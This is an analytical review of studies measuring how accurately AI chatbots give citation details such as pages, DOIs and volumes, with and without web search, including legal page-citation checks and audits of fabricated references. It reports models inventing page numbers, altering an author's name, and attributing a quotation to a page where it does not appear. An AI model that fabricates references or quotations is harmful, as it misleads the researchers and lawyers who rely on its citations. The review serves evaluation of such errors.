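A model that hasn't stored a page number can look it up if it has web search, and people mostly use chatbots that way. The tester should therefore repeat the same questions with search switched on to measure how good the model's references are in ordinary use. Comparing this run with the closed-book run can also show whether the model still relies on memory when it could look the details up. If search fully made up for gaps in memory, the model would be equally accurate on famous and obscure papers that were equally easy to find online.

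Rao and Callison-Burch tested three models with search on the 931 papers in their multi-version answer key. The papers come from four disciplines and fall into three tiers:

- 393 popular papers from 2010 to 2022, the most cited in the chosen journals and conferences
- 347 little-cited papers from 2015 to 2025, typically with fewer than ten citations
- 191 recent papers from 2025 and 2026, mostly too new for the models to have stored

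GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash each wrote a record for every paper. They got 83.6% of the scorable fields right, but only 50.9% of the records had every field right. The table gives the share of correct answers for each field, with the three models combined.

| Field | Popular | Little cited | Recent | All papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of publication | 99.4% | 92.0% | 72.4% | 91.1% |
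| First author | 97.3% | 90.4% | 79.8% | 91.1% |
| Year | 98.7% | 88.3% | 67.0% | 88.3% |
| Venue | 97.4% | 88.0% | 67.0% | 87.6% |
| Volume | 89.8% | 82.5% | 57.2% | 83.3% |
| Title | 90.6% | 74.4% | 71.6% | 80.6% |
| Pages | 93.2% | 74.9% | 41.4% | 77.5% |
| DOI | 90.0% | 73.0% | 52.2% | 75.5% |
| Issue | 74.1% | 71.5% | 59.3% | 72.0% |
| All fields | 92.7% | 82.0% | 65.0% | 83.6% |

Titles scored surprisingly low, given that the question included them. Most of the failures were partial matches, often with only small differences in wording or formatting. Partial matches made up 13.9% of titles, so counting them as correct would raise the share of fully correct records to only about 65%, even if those records had no other errors. Issue numbers scored lowest mainly because the models left them out of about a quarter of the records.

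With web search on, the models got 93.2% of page ranges right for popular papers. In Niimi's closed-book test, page numbers were unreliable even for highly cited papers, so search probably supplied many of the correct ranges.

### Wrong papers, wrong details and empty fields

Rao and Callison-Burch describe two patterns of error. In one, the model returns the record of a different paper, so several fields are wrong together. When the year was wrong, for example, the venue was also wrong 87% of the time and the DOI 91% of the time. In the other, the model identifies the right paper but makes an isolated error. When the title was wrong, the first author was wrong only 33% of the time.

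Records describing the wrong paper were much rarer than these figures suggest. Of the 1,372 faulty records, 895 had only one or two errors, and 14 had three or more values from another work. The remaining 463 had at least three errors of mixed kinds. Empty fields probably explain much of the clustering of errors, since they account for 62% of all errors and about 70% of the errors in venues. A model that can't find a paper may leave out its venue, volume and DOI together without confusing it with another work.

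Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that checking the author, venue and year is enough to catch a record for the wrong paper. That check is useful, but it would miss an isolated error in the page numbers, which are the most important details to verify in a test of exact knowledge.

### Does the fall in accuracy show reliance on memory?

Accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for popular ones, which Rao and Callison-Burch take as evidence that models rely heavily on memory even when they can search. But recent papers are also harder to find, because search engines and databases take time to index them. GPT-5's training data ended in October 2024, so the model shouldn't have stored AI papers from 2025 or 2026. It got 59.7% of the fields right for the 2025 papers but only 34.6% for the 2026 ones. Memory can't explain that 25-point drop, which Rao and Callison-Burch attribute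 to indexing.

The differences between models also count against memory as the main explanation.

| Model | Popular | Little cited | Recent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7% | 81.4% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.4% | 77.8% | 54.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.1% | 86.8% | 83.4% |

Gemini's stated cutoff is January 2025, so it shouldn't have stored many of the recent papers either. Yet it was only 3.4 points less accurate on them than on the little-cited ones, while GPT-5 and Claude were 23 to 25 points less accurate. Most of the recent papers' details must therefore have been available online. The larger drops for GPT-5 and Claude probably reflect how well their search tools worked and how well they used the results. GPT-5 consulted a median of 50 sources per record, compared with eight for Gemini, so consulting more sources wasn't enough to close the gap.

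The gap between popular and little-cited papers is better evidence about memory, because databases cover both groups about equally well. When GPT-5 and Claude looked papers up in a bibliographic service, the lookups failed for 10.6% of popular papers, 9.2% of little-cited ones and 14.7% of recent ones. Accuracy was still 10.7 points lower for little-cited papers than for popular ones.

Memory may not account for all of that gap either. The details of popular papers appear on many more web pages, and some of the little-cited papers date from after the models' training. The first-author field allows a rough correction for such differences. The model could copy the name from the question, but accuracy on that field still fell by 6.9 points from popular to little-cited papers, compared with 18.3 points for page numbers. The extra fall of about 11 points is a rough estimate of how much memory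 helped with popular papers' page numbers. It is probably too high, because it also includes any difference in how often the page numbers appear online. For volumes, the extra fall was only 0.4 points.

GPT-5 also answered 49 questions without searching, 48 of them about popular papers, and got 85.1% of the fields right. This is the closest the study comes to a closed-book test, but GPT-5 controlled when to search and may have skipped searching for the papers it could recall best. The score also includes the title and first author, which GPT-5 could copy.

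Rao and Callison-Burch write that models commonly find the right paper and then reconstruct its bibliographic record from memory. They acknowledge that the companies' search tools don't show whether a model copied a value from a web page or recalled it. Their study therefore can't establish how often models fill in these details from memory.

### Running the same questions without search

Repeating the test on the same 931 papers with web search switched off would help settle the question. The tester would keep the models and wording the same and compare the two answers for each field.

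| Closed-book answer | Answer with search | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Recalled, found or both |
| Wrong or empty | Right | Found through search |
| Right | Wrong | Search led to another paper, another version or a bad source |
| Wrong | The same wrong value | Recalled in spite of the search, or copied from a page with the same error |
| Wrong | A different wrong value | A bad source or a new guess |

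The most revealing result is a wrong value that the model gives both with and without search. Without search, GPT-4.1 gave 945–963 as the pages of the paper by Lewis and colleagues. If it gives the same range after searching, and no web page has that range, it almost certainly didn't get it from the search.

Within the same field and tier, the tester can also compare details the model recalled in the closed-book run with those it didn't. For example, a model might recall the pages of 10 out of 100 little-cited papers without search. With search, it might get the pages right for nine of those 10 (90%) and 66 of the other 90 (73%). That difference would suggest that memory still helps, although the papers the model recalled may also be easier to find online.

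The tester could separate these explanations by giving the model a copy of a paper's record with one detail changed, such as 9495 instead of 9459, and telling it to use that record. If the model still answers 9459, it has used its memory. If it answers 9495, it has copied the record, whether or not it has stored the right number.

### Copying a record and exporting it

Fetching records from a database made the models' references more accurate. Rao and Callison-Burch built a tool that retrieves records from the Zotero Translation Server, which they had also used for the answer key. They first let GPT-5 and Claude call the tool while searching. Accuracy rose from 80.9% to 85.3%, but the models introduced errors into 4.8% of the fields that had been correct.

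In another version, which included Gemini, a program fetched the database record after the model had written its own. The model then compared the two and was told to use the database values if the titles matched. Accuracy rose from 83.6% to 91.5%, and the share of fully correct records rose from 50.9% to 78.3%. The models introduced errors into only 0.8% of the fields that had been right. The largest gains were for issue numbers (22.1 percentage points), DOIs (14.9) and pages (13.0).

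Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that separating searching from revising helps. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the program in the published procedure looks up each paper by the web address, DOI or title in the benchmark's own data, whereas GPT-5 and Claude had to find the identifier themselves. Someone who asks a chatbot for a half-remembered paper doesn't have such data to search with.

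Szeider (2026), in *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, isolated the effect of having the model write out the record. He gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 vague descriptions of 104 papers from dblp, such as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025". The model tried to find the papers with ordinary web search, by searching dblp and writing the records itself, and by searching dblp and having a program export the records directly to a file. The results are averages over three runs.

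| Result | Web search | dblp, written by the model | dblp, exported directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect record | 28.2% | 47.1% | 82.7% |
| Right paper, details missing | 16.4% | 36.5% | 0% |
| Right paper, wrong details | 6.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Wrong paper | 18.6% | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Not found | 30.1% | 1.3% | 1.6% |

With dblp, the model found the right paper about 83% of the time, whether it wrote the record itself or exported it directly. When it wrote the record itself, it left out details such as the DOI, volume or pages for 44% of the papers it had found. Direct export avoided this, and was certain to score perfectly on every paper found because Szeider also took the right answers from dblp.

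Rao and Callison-Burch attribute these omissions to the model rebuilding the records from memory. But a model working from memory would probably have got some page numbers wrong, and this one gave no wrong details. It may have treated the missing fields as unimportant, or dblp's search results may not have included them.

The errors with web search on look more like they came from memory or guesswork. For example, Claude changed the name "Ma'mon Abu Hammad" to "Manal Abu Hammad" and invented page numbers when it couldn't find the real ones.

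### Wrong pages in court citations

Models can also miss a wrong page reference even when they are given the text of the page. Lawyers often cite the exact page of a decision that supports a claim. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, took such citations from American court opinions and legal briefs and changed some of them. He gave 13 models, one of them in two settings, the passage containing the citation and the text it pointed to, then asked whether the text supported the claim.

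The models caught 93–100% of the errors when the citation pointed to a different case, but when only the page was wrong, they caught 37–61% in opinions and 52–83% in briefs. Some of the page errors they missed may not have been real errors, since a neighbouring page can support the same claim. Legal analysts who checked a sample agreed with Verma's labels 84–88% of the time.

In one example, Verma changed a citation to a decision about a Donald Trump casino from page 364, which was correct, to page 371, which discusses competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted page 371 as support for a claim about reading statements in context, and quoted a sentence that isn't on the page. If the sentence appears elsewhere in the decision, GPT-5 may have recalled it from training. Otherwise, it made the sentence up. In about two-thirds of the errors GPT-5 missed, it attributed something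 to the page that wasn't there.

A stricter prompt required the models to check that any quoted words were on the page. With it, GPT-5 caught 68.8% of the wrong pages on court opinions, up from 55.5%, but it also rejected 16.9% of the valid citations, up from 11.6%.

Models that have to find the decisions themselves also can't always get a copy with page numbers. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) inserted errors into excerpts from legal briefs and gave GPT-5 access to web search and a free case database. It caught 84.4% of all errors but only 52.8% of the wrong page references. Of the decisions that the tested models retrieved, 19.9% had no usable text or no page numbers, which often appear only in paid databases. Better access would help, but Verma's results suggest that many errors would remain. A tester shouldn't rely on a model to decide whether a page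 reference is right, even if the model can open the source.

### False references in published papers

Audits of published papers have found many false references but provide little information about errors in page numbers. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that four large collections of papers gained 146,932 made-up references in 2025. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) reports that an audit in *The Lancet* found 4,046 in biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. Both audits counted only references whose titles they couldn't find, so they left out real titles with the wrong pages. *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2026) describes 30 false references in computing education papers. Thirteen were wholly invented, and the other 17 combined a real title with at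 least some false authors. One of the 17 also gave a first page, 974, on which no paper in the volume begins. The researchers selected references with real titles for checking because the listed authors didn't match, so these numbers don't show that authors are wrong more often than pages. To measure how often page numbers are wrong, an audit would have to check every field of a random sample of references, including those with the right title and authors.
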